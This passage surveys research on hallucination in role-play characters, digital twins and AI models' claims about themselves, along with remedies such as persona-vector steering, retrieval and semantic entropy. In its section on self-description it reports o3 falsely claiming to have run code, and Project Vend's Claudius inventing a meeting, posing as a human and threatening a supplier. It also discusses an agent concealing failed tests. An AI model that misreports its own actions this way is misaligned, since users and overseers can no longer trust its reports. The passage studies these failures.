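A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would accept the first reply and reject the third, although the opposite is correct for this character. The fourth reply is wrong both as fact and for the character, but a reader could easily miss the invention because it fits Marcus Aurelius, who spent years fighting along the Danube.

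*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "character hallucination" for knowledge that does not fit a character's identity and era. In its example, a person from ancient Rome who is asked to write Python should be confused rather than start coding. This definition clearly covers the first reply but covers the fourth less clearly, because the emperor shows no modern knowledge there. A broader definition, which counts any statement that does not fit the character, covers both.

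Some users may want a character to know things the real person could not have known. A teacher might enjoy hearing a simulated Marcus Aurelius compare Stoicism with computer programming, and Shao and colleagues see some promise in giving great minds of the past modern knowledge. Such a reply is a hallucination only if the user or operator wants the character to be faithful to the historical emperor.

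### Training a model to be puzzled

Shao and colleagues trained a copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, for each of nine characters, including Julius Caesar, Beethoven and Hermione Granger. They gave GPT-3.5 a profile of each character, usually a Wikipedia page, and had it list scenes that had probably happened in the character's life, then write them out with dialogue and the character's thoughts. They trained each copy on between 1,400 and 2,200 of these scenes.

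Shao and colleagues also added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which someone keeps questioning the character about things it could not know and the character responds with ignorance or bewilderment. They report that the trained models then also portrayed the characters as ignorant of anachronisms that did not appear in the scenes.

The researchers illustrate the effect by asking several versions of Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a standard sorting algorithm, in Python. Alpaca, another model built on LLaMA 7B, and a Beethoven trained without protective scenes both answered the question. The Beethoven trained with protective scenes said he did not understand. ChatGPT's Beethoven said he did not know Python, but then compared arranging notes in a piece of music to arranging elements in "a sorting algorithm".

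This one example is most of the evidence that protective scenes reduce hallucination. GPT-3.5 also rated the trained characters better at avoiding hallucination than two other models of the same size, but those models also differed from the trained characters in many other ways.

Protective scenes also don't stop a model from inventing details about the character's own time. When asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven said that his mother had worked as a seamstress in Vienna and helped him in his early years there. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues present this answer as closer to how a real person would talk about his parents than the other models' replies. It does sound more personal, perhaps because the model had trained on scenes in which GPT-3.5 made up the details.

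### A character at one point in a story

A model can also give a character knowledge of events from later in that character's own life. Harry Potter marries Ginny Weasley, but a model playing him in his fifth year at school should not show knowledge of the marriage. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this error a point-in-time character hallucination, in which the character displays knowledge that contradicts its identity or its place in the story's timeline.

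TimeChara contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The questions test both what has happened so far in the story and what the character has witnessed. Ron, for instance, was in the room when Harry received the Invisibility Cloak, but Hermione was not. Other questions contain a false premise that the character should correct, such as how Harry got into Slytherin, when he is in Gryffindor.

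The table shows GPT-4o's results on a sample of 600 questions. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer using a description of what the character should know at that point.

| Question about | Example | Prompt only | With added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Asking first-year Harry who his wife is | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| A past event the character missed | Asking Hermione whether she saw Harry get the cloak | 74.0% | 84.0% |
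| A past event the character saw | Asking Ron the same question | 90.0% | 83.0% |
| Other past facts, some with a false premise | Asking second-year Harry who Dobby is | 65.5% | 68.5% |

The prompt already told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. The added checks, which Ahn and colleagues call narrative experts, use the same model in separate steps. The model first identifies the book and chapter the question refers to. If that chapter is in the character's future, the program adds a warning not to answer. Otherwise, the model checks whether the character was present and, if not, the program adds a warning that the character was absent.

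GPT-4o evidently had information about the order of events, since it could place most questions in the right chapter when a separate step required it. With the checks, characters also failed more often to recall events they had witnessed, because the checks sometimes wrongly placed an event in the future or the character elsewhere.

Retrieval can make this kind of hallucination worse. With a prompt alone, GPT-4 Turbo handled 46.5% of questions about the future correctly. Adding relevant passages from anywhere in the series lowered the figure to 33.5%, presumably because some of the passages revealed later events. Limiting the search to earlier passages raised it to 50.0%.

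All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The scoring may also have favoured characters that said too much. GPT-4 Turbo gave slightly lower personality ratings to characters that admitted ignorance, and Ahn and colleagues think its ratings were biased towards characters that disclosed information freely.

### Recognising the boundary and answering anyway

A model that reveals something its character could not know may have failed to recognize the limits of the character's knowledge, or recognized them and answered anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish these two failures. It uses 40 real and fictional characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. They include Confucius, Don Quixote, King Sejong and the professional gamer Faker. Two reviewers from each region checked the questions.

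The model completes the test's two stages in separate conversations. In one example, the model plays Shakespeare and gets questions about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*.

1. The model answers yes or no when asked whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon. The right answer is always no.
2. The model is given the question of who taught Beth Harmon to play chess, with five options. The right choice is "I cannot answer that question". One of the others is the true answer, Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage.

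Other questions are about modern things, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies. The first stage has 680 questions and the second has 1,332. Han and colleagues paired the results and sorted each second-stage question into one of four groups, depending on whether the model recognised the boundary and whether it abstained. The first column of figures in the table below covers every abstention, whether or not the model had recognised the boundary.

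| Model | Abstained | Recognised the boundary but answered | Did not recognise it and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 72.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 50.3% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4% | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 52.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1% | 37.4% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.5% | 24.7% | 15.8% |

All six models answered questions they recognised as outside the character's knowledge more often than they failed to recognise such questions. The newest models did this mainly with questions about other people. GPT-5.5 did it on 87.8% of those questions but only 4.5% of questions about modern things. It would probably respond well if asked about Python while playing the emperor, but still name Beth Harmon's teacher while playing Shakespeare.

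Han and colleagues attribute many of these failures to models not suppressing knowledge they have. To check, they had each model play Beth Harmon and asked who taught her chess. In cases where a model had recognised the boundary and then chosen the true answer, five of the six models also passed this check 78% to 100% of the time.

That explanation doesn't account for false answers, so it fits some models much better than others. GPT-4o recognised the boundary but still answered about 571 of the 732 questions about other people, and only 60 of those answers were true. The rest were false, such as naming the orphanage's librarian instead of its custodian. When GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary but still answered, about 81% of its answers were true, compared with about 95% for Gemini.

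The design may also exaggerate the gap between recognising and abstaining. A model that tends to answer "no" would do well in the first stage without understanding the limits of the character's knowledge. The second-stage prompt includes instructions to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say, which conflict when the character would not know the answer.

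When GPT-4o answered both stages in one conversation, its abstentions on questions about other people rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. Asking about the boundary first could therefore be an easy remedy, but Han and colleagues caution that the model may simply have been staying consistent with its earlier "no".

The gap also varied by region, averaging 56.0% for Spanish characters, 48.6% for English-speaking ones, 45.7% for Chinese, 37.9% for Indonesian and 36.5% for Korean. Han and colleagues suggest that models are worse at suppressing facts about well-documented characters. But only the historical characters play roles in the test, so each average is based on four characters. One of them is Rocky Balboa, who could well know what a smartphone is if the model plays him as he appears in the 2015 film *Creed*.

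### Memory limited to what a character could have seen

A program can also keep facts the character should not know out of the model's context. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Sherlock Holmes works out that a messenger is a retired sergeant of Marines. Inspector Lestrade is not there, so a model playing him should not confirm it. If the program searches the whole novel, it may add that scene to the model's context.

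Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, built a memory system called ReverieMem to prevent this. One store holds first-person summaries of the scenes each character took part in, and another holds facts labelled with the characters who could know them. A character can know a fact from taking part in or observing an event, from belonging to an organisation that shares the fact, or because it is common knowledge in the character's world. The system retrieves only facts that carry the character's label, and prompts the model to admit ignorance if those facts do not support an answer. A third store holds examples of how the character behaves in different situations.

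Their test, KBF-QA, has 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should refuse the other 1,944. The overall score is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

Here n₁ and a₁ are the number of answerable questions and the accuracy on them, and n₂ and a₂ are the same for questions the character should refuse. For ReverieMem, this gives 4,386 / (2,442/0.681 + 1,944/0.812) ≈ 73.3%. A character that refused everything would score zero.

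| Method, all using GPT-5-mini | Answerable questions | Questions to refuse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld, the best earlier method | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without the knowledge limit | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem with shuffled labels | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

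Ordinary retrieval helped characters recall facts but made them much worse at refusing, as it did in TimeChara. The last two rows suggest that accurate labels account for much of ReverieMem's advantage.

However, the comparison gives ReverieMem an advantage, because the same judgements about who could know a fact determine both what it may retrieve and which questions a character should refuse. The other methods did not have those labels. Tang and colleagues checked the questions themselves, without independent annotators. ReverieMem also failed on nearly a fifth of the questions it should have refused. Limiting retrieval cannot remove what a model learned about a famous novel in training.

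### How closely models imitate real people

Models also play people outside fiction. A digital twin imitates one real person, using their posts, messages or interviews. A synthetic respondent answers a survey as someone with a given age, job or income might. Companies interview user personas, which represent groups of customers. In each case, someone may rely on the answers to learn about real people.

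*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict what a particular person would say. A model read someone's earlier posts or messages and chose that person's real reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 76.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 90.2% on characters from novels and 84.4% on Telegram users, but only 53.9% on users of a Chinese microblog.

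The microblog figure may be the most informative because the wrong options in that test were real replies from other users. For the novels, language models wrote the wrong options, so a model could score well by spotting the line that a person had written.

Models did worse when they had to write the reply themselves. GPT-5, acting as judge, picked the generated reply as the best match for the person at most 48.5% of the time. Recalling facts about the person was among the models' weakest skills. On 50 microblog questions, GPT-5 got 30 right and a majority vote of three people got 33, a difference too small to show much.

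*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict what a person does, rather than what they say, using 1,001 people and characters from biographies and fiction. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right next action from four options 57.4% of the time.

Evidence from larger studies is mixed. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 simulation of 1,000 real people by Park and others as showing that well-made personas can come close to real behaviour. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes later large-scale research as finding that digital twins capture relative differences between people but struggle with an individual's unique judgements. For example, a twin might correctly show that Anna is more conservative than Ben but get Anna's view of a particular tax wrong.

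None of these scores measures how often a twin invents facts. A twin can choose the wrong reply without inventing anything, or match someone's opinions and tone while making up a holiday.

### Where the record is silent

Every record leaves things out. Suppose a survey respondent's four-line profile describes her as a 46-year-old nurse in Leeds who voted Labour. If an interviewer asks about her evenings, the model playing her may mention night shifts, which her job makes likely, or two daughters, whom the profile does not mention, and both details sound equally natural.

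Refusing to go beyond the profile would make the respondent useless, since researchers create her to answer questions the profile does not cover. They need a way to tell reasonable inference from invention. One possible test has three steps:

1. Identify the line in the profile that supports the claim. "Nurse" supports night shifts, but no line supports two daughters.
2. Estimate how often the claim is true of real people who match the profile. Suppose 80% of them work some nights and 15% have two daughters. With a penalty of 3 for a false claim, the threshold is again 75%, so the night shifts pass and the daughters do not.
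3. Change the supporting line and ask again in new conversations. If the nurse becomes an accountant, the night shifts should mostly disappear. If the daughters remain whatever the profile says, they come from the model's habits.

This is a suggested method, not an established one. A claim that passes can still be wrong about an individual, since one in five of these nurses works no nights, so the respondent should present the claim as likely rather than as a recorded fact.

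Researchers can check a digital twin's answers against those of the real person it simulates. They could withhold 20 of the person's 100 survey answers from the twin, let it answer or abstain on those questions, and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Personas that models write themselves

Detailed records of real people are expensive, so researchers and companies often have a model write the profiles. Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open models to see how such profiles affect survey results. The simplest personas used only census data on age, sex, race and state. Others added facts such as income and occupation, then political views and hobbies. The most detailed were free-form descriptions written by the model.

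The more of each persona the models wrote, the less the results resembled the real population. When Llama 3.1 70B simulated the 2024 US presidential election, the census personas came closest to the actual result, while the most detailed personas had the Democrats winning every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, although those results were probably in the models' training data. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right.

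The drift went beyond politics. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper car, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Their descriptions often included words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship.

The error in these profiles becomes visible only when thousands of personas share tastes that the real population does not. A profile of a proud volunteer who loves musicals is believable on its own, and there is no real individual to check it against.

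### Inventions that stay the same

Checking whether repeated answers disagree works well for detecting invented birthdays, because a model that is guessing has 365 dates to choose from. It works less well for invented beliefs, because there are often only a few possible answers and the profile may strongly favour one, so the model may give the same invented answer each time.

Suppose the Leeds nurse supports higher taxes in 95% of conversations, only because the model associates that view with Labour-voting nurses. Answers from two conversations would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905). The belief would pass a consistency check, although nobody ever recorded it.

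Within one conversation, an invention also stays in the context. Once the nurse has mentioned two daughters, the model will probably mention them again, much as GPT-4o seemed to stick to its earlier "no". If a program saves the conversation as part of her profile, the persona data will then support later statements about the daughters. A researcher can detect the invention only by recording where each line of the profile came from.

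### Citing the record or abstaining

Truss built PersonaCite to keep personas' claims tied to evidence. It creates user personas from what customers have written or said in public posts and other channels. Each time a designer asks a question, the program retrieves relevant material and instructs the model to claim only what that material supports. If there is too little, the persona says so. A summary afterwards links its claims to the original posts.

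Truss also proposes a "provenance card" for each persona, listing where the data came from, which models the system uses, how many people and messages the persona represents, and which topics the data does not cover. A designer could then see, for example, that a persona's views on price are based on 400 messages but its views on privacy are based on three.

Fourteen professionals in design, research and related fields tried the system. They liked the source links and admissions of ignorance, but worried that personas might go slightly beyond the evidence. They also found it hard to tell one customer's opinion from a wider pattern; a persona could accurately cite a single angry post and still misrepresent most customers.

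Truss found that users valued the citations, but it did not test whether the personas' answers were correct, so it does not show that the citations prevented invented facts. A designer still has to check that the cited post supports the claim.

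## When an assistant invents facts about itself

An assistant with no assigned character is still a persona, but much less is recorded about it than about Beethoven, usually just a name, a developer and a list of tools. Users still ask it what they might ask a colleague, such as how it got a figure or whether it checked a source. Four kinds of material could ground its answers.

| Material | A statement it could support | Main weakness |
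|---|---|---|
| The developer's documents | "My training data ends in March." | Much of what a model has read about chatbots describes older ones. |
| The system prompt | "I can search the web." | The operator may leave things out or get them wrong. |
| The log of the conversation and tool use | "I ran the tests, and two failed." | A long log may not fit in the context window. |
| The model's own computation | "I added the units first." | The model may have no access to it. |

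Claims about actions are the easiest to check, because running a program or sending an email leaves an entry in the log.

### Code that never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tools in these tests, so it could not run code, but it often claimed that it had. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number, and the model gave a number that it claimed to have tested in Python. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model claimed to have copied it incorrectly. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

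The excuse about copying is as ungrounded as the original claim, but a programmer might say the same thing after a real mistake. A user who did not know that the model lacked tools would have had little reason to doubt it.

Transluce also found that false claims of having run code were more common from OpenAI's reasoning models, which include o3, than from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its researchers were looking for such claims, partly by having another model play the user, so the results do not measure how often ordinary users see them. Some of the same claims would be true in ChatGPT, where o3 can run Python.

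### A shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a longer episode. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract in person.

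The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes described a meeting with that team that never happened, at which someone supposedly explained that Claudius had been altered, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be human.

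Claudius's claim about the blazer contradicted its system prompt, which said "You are a digital agent" and explained that humans at Andon Labs would do the physical work. But the prompt also described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Most of these details would also fit a human shopkeeper.

Claudius needed the notes because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window. But they made the record worse, because an invented meeting in the notes could ground later statements about that meeting, just as the invented daughters in a survey respondent's saved profile could ground later statements about them.

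Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how it ended. The company acknowledges that parts of the setup were misleading, since Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up, an invention that was less strange but may have mattered more to the business.

### Invention and concealment

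A false report about an action can be an invention or an attempt to hide something. Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed. If the log contains no test run, the agent has invented one. If the log records two failed tests, the agent may have misread the result or be concealing it. A developer would need more evidence to conclude that the agent is concealing the result, such as reasoning in which it plans to leave out the failures.

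The o3 conversations look more like invention, since the model had no real test result to hide. It did have some evidence against its claims, because its context contained no tool or tool output. Whether the model used that evidence is unknown.

Whether a model believes its own false statement affects which remedy is likely to work. Researchers at Anthropic tested ways to stop models from making statements they believe to be false. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. Such training could help an agent that has registered two failed tests but reports no failures, though it may do less for a model that cannot tell whether it ran any tests.

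### Why models make these claims

An assistant may invent facts about itself because its role comes from human writing. When a person writes "I checked it on my laptop", they usually have a laptop. A model that learned to continue such text may produce the same sentence in the same circumstances, such as after someone questions a calculation. According to a theory called the persona selection model, pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training brings out one of them.

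Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found some support for this theory. They examined 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and looked for directions in the activations that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished chat model still changed its behaviour, so post-training did not create the traits from scratch. The researchers did not test hallucination or claims to be human.

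*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with those of the default assistant. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant, which lay close to one end of this scale. A model that had only been pretrained had a similar scale, whose assistant end was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

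The three models usually kept their identity when playing a role close to the assistant. For instance, a model told to act as a lawyer would say it was a language model that could give legal advice. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations slightly away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to adopt the role completely. A similar shift could lead a digital agent that runs a shop to present itself as a human shopkeeper wearing a blazer. The researchers also found that models often drifted from the assistant when users pressed them to reflect on their own processes. Anthropic's employees were questioning Claudius about what it was, but the company's account of the episode includes no measurement of the model's activations.

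A second explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards these claims. A grader that sees only the final answer may score "I verified this in Python" higher than "I estimated this", whether or not any code ran. Training with tools could have a similar effect if it teaches a model to answer as though tools were always available. Transluce suggested both possibilities. Its comparison of OpenAI's models is consistent with both, because developers train reasoning models more heavily with reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model and have the grader check the tool log for only one of them.

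Transluce hypothesized that missing reasoning may explain some of o3's follow-up answers. Before it replies, o3 writes out reasoning that the user does not see, and OpenAI's system removes this text from the context before the next turn. If the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model no longer has the best evidence and has to produce a plausible history. The hypothesis cannot explain why o3 claimed to have run code in its first reply, when the reasoning was still there. Researchers could test it by asking the same follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning left in.

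Finally, models may lack access to their own computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. Its answer was correct, but its explanation was a hallucination about itself.

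Models have some information about themselves. The *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way and found that the models could report the behaviour when asked. A model could therefore describe a general habit correctly and still invent the steps behind a particular answer. The report also found that adding a single vector to a model's activations could reproduce many such effects. So an accurate self-description may come from the same simple change that produces the behaviour, without the model inspecting its past computation.

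### Hallucination as a character trait

If the assistant is a character, a tendency to make things up could be one of its traits. Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2025, when they introduced persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, summarise how to extract one:

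1. Write five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to.
2. Ask 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 responses.
3. Average the activations over the words of each response, then over each of the two groups.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, the vector is

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

where h̄₊ is the average for responses with the trait and h̄₋ the average for those without it. Suppose that activations contained only two numbers, and that the averages were (5, 2) for invented answers and (3, 3) for careful ones. The vector would be (2, −1). Subtracting half of it from (5, 2) gives (4, 2.5), which is halfway to the careful average. Steering against hallucination means making such a subtraction while the model writes. It is the same operation that made Gemma decline questions about famous players, with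 a different direction.

Developers can also use the vectors to monitor fine-tuning, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. They can record the average activations on a fixed set of prompts before and after training and measure how far the average has moved along v. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that if training adds a constant shift b to the activations, and b = αv, then training has had the same effect as steering with strength α. Its main example is a model that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. A control model trained on secure code gave none. On this account, the training had moved the model along an existing direction for evil. A large movement along the hallucination vector would similarly suggest that the model had become more likely to invent things, even if the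 training data seemed harmless.

### Learning true facts and inventing false ones

Even true facts can have this effect, as Chen and Arditi (2025) found in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 20 rewordings of each of 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, and its hallucination score rose. They argue that new facts are like invented ones for the model, because its earlier training supports neither. The model may learn the facts, but it may also learn to be the kind of assistant that states things it is unsure of.

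Chen and Arditi then tried to bring the score back down in two ways. The first was to subtract the vector whenever the trained model answered. The second, preventative steering, was to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. If the added vector already pushes the model towards inventing facts, there is less need for training to change the parameters in that direction.

| Model | Accuracy on new facts | Hallucination score (0–100) |
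|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | about 20 |
| Trained without steering | 93% | higher |
| Trained, vector subtracted when answering | 37% | about 20 |
| Trained with preventative steering | 79% | about 20 |

Both methods returned the score to its original level, but subtracting the vector lowered accuracy on true, recently learned facts by 56 percentage points, compared with 14 for preventative steering. Subtraction also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

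Preventative steering had much less effect when the training data contained hallucinations. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on such data and applied the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They also measured the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the models complied with.

| Model | Hallucination at strength 3 | Harmful requests fulfilled, strength 0 → 3 |
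|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Without steering, training on the trait data raised trait expression to 89–100%, so the strongest setting removed only part of the hallucination. Tang and colleagues steered one layer of each model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain some of the difference. Each result also comes from a single run.

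Subtracting the vector from the original models, which had not been trained to hallucinate, reduced hallucination to below 6% in all three. The writing usually stayed coherent, but in Llama the coherence score fell to 40%. Izawa and colleagues think such damage occurs because the usual method changes activations that carry everything the model is computing. Changing only three attention heads gave them the best balance between trait and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons across two models and six traits.

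### What the vector measures

A hallucination vector would be most useful if it identified every kind of ungrounded statement, including a false claim to have run code. The extraction method does not guarantee this, because researchers compare a model told to fabricate with a model told not to, and do not compare facts the model has learned with facts it has not. The resulting vector could represent a willingness to answer, an inventive style, or obedience to an odd instruction.

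The experiment with new facts suggests that a large part of the vector's effect is on the model's willingness to answer. The model had already been trained on the 1,000 facts, yet subtracting the vector suppressed more than half of its correct answers. Some of that loss was probably general damage to the model, since its MMLU scores also fell.

The results on harmful requests suggest that hallucination overlaps with compliance. Preventative steering at strengths up to 1.25 produced most of the change in how the models responded to harmful requests, while hallucination remained above 96%. Training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened refusal. Before any steering, Llama fulfilled 61% of the harmful requests after that training, compared with 8% after training on sycophantic answers. A model that learns to answer a question about an invented battle may be learning, more generally,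 not to decline. This fits the link between unfamiliar names and refusal in Gemma. This explanation is incomplete, because the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe prompts in another set, XSTest, after strong steering.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open models. Hallucination was among the traits that the models showed little of by default and that steering increased most. The low default score, measured on questions meant to bring out the trait, cannot mean that the models seldom hallucinate, because models of this size make many factual errors in ordinary tests. The score seems to measure open fabrication rather than less obvious errors, such as a wrong date.

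The vector also measures the degree of hallucination poorly. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers wrote system prompts that called for each trait at five levels and checked whether activation along the matching vector rose with the level. The relationship was notably weak for hallucination, and they attribute this to the complexity of the behaviour.

Another study, *HACK* (2025), casts doubt on any single direction, although it used a different kind of steering vector. Steering reduced errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, but not errors that came from lacking it. This makes sense because changing the activations can bring out a fact the model has learned but cannot supply a missing one.

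False self-descriptions could belong to either group. Claudius's system prompt called it a digital agent, so its claim about the blazer resembles an error made despite available knowledge, and steering might have prevented it. A model asked how it added two numbers may be unable to give a true account. The published tests of the hallucination vector score answers to general questions, not claims about the model's own actions. A researcher could extend them by giving a model tools in half of its conversations and asking in all of them whether it had run any code, then comparing movement along the vector with the tool log.

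## What reduces hallucination, and at what cost

Steering a model against hallucination also suppressed some of the true facts it had learned. Most other remedies have drawbacks too, usually extra time, extra expense or fewer correct answers.

### Search and retrieval

Web search works very well for short factual questions. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues measured about 50% for GPT-5 without search.

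Fan and colleagues wrote a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, and the model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program opens the sources and counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is incorrect or doesn't support the claim. For code, the program looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and counts whole responses instead of individual claims.

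Averaged over the four subjects, web search lowered the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rose slightly on code, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

The results on research questions show which errors remain. The middle column below is the total minus the share of claims with a wrong reference.

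| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference that does not support the claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but GPT-5.2 still attached unsupported claims to real papers almost as often as it did without search. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss this mistake.

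Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. Claude also cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT more research papers, which may explain part of Claude's advantage. The judging program agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of decisions about support.

If a web page is wrong and the model reports it accurately, the claim still passes this test, just as "Wallace" would pass when the catalogue names him. Retrieved pages can also make a model more willing to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. For Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval raised the average share of right answers from 22.7% to 38.6% and lowered that of wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, right answers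 rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less often.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

A developer can also try to catch a hallucination after the model has written it. The best-known method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It looks for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers again. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

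1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. "KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" go in one group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more meanings.

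In the simplest version, the formula is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. Suppose eight answers name KRAS G12C, one names KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The entropy is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

If the answers split 4-3-3 instead, it is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

Ten answers with the same meaning would have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30. A chatbot that abstained above 0.9 would answer in the first case and decline in the second. The full method also weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simply counting the answers with each meaning worked about as well.

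Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

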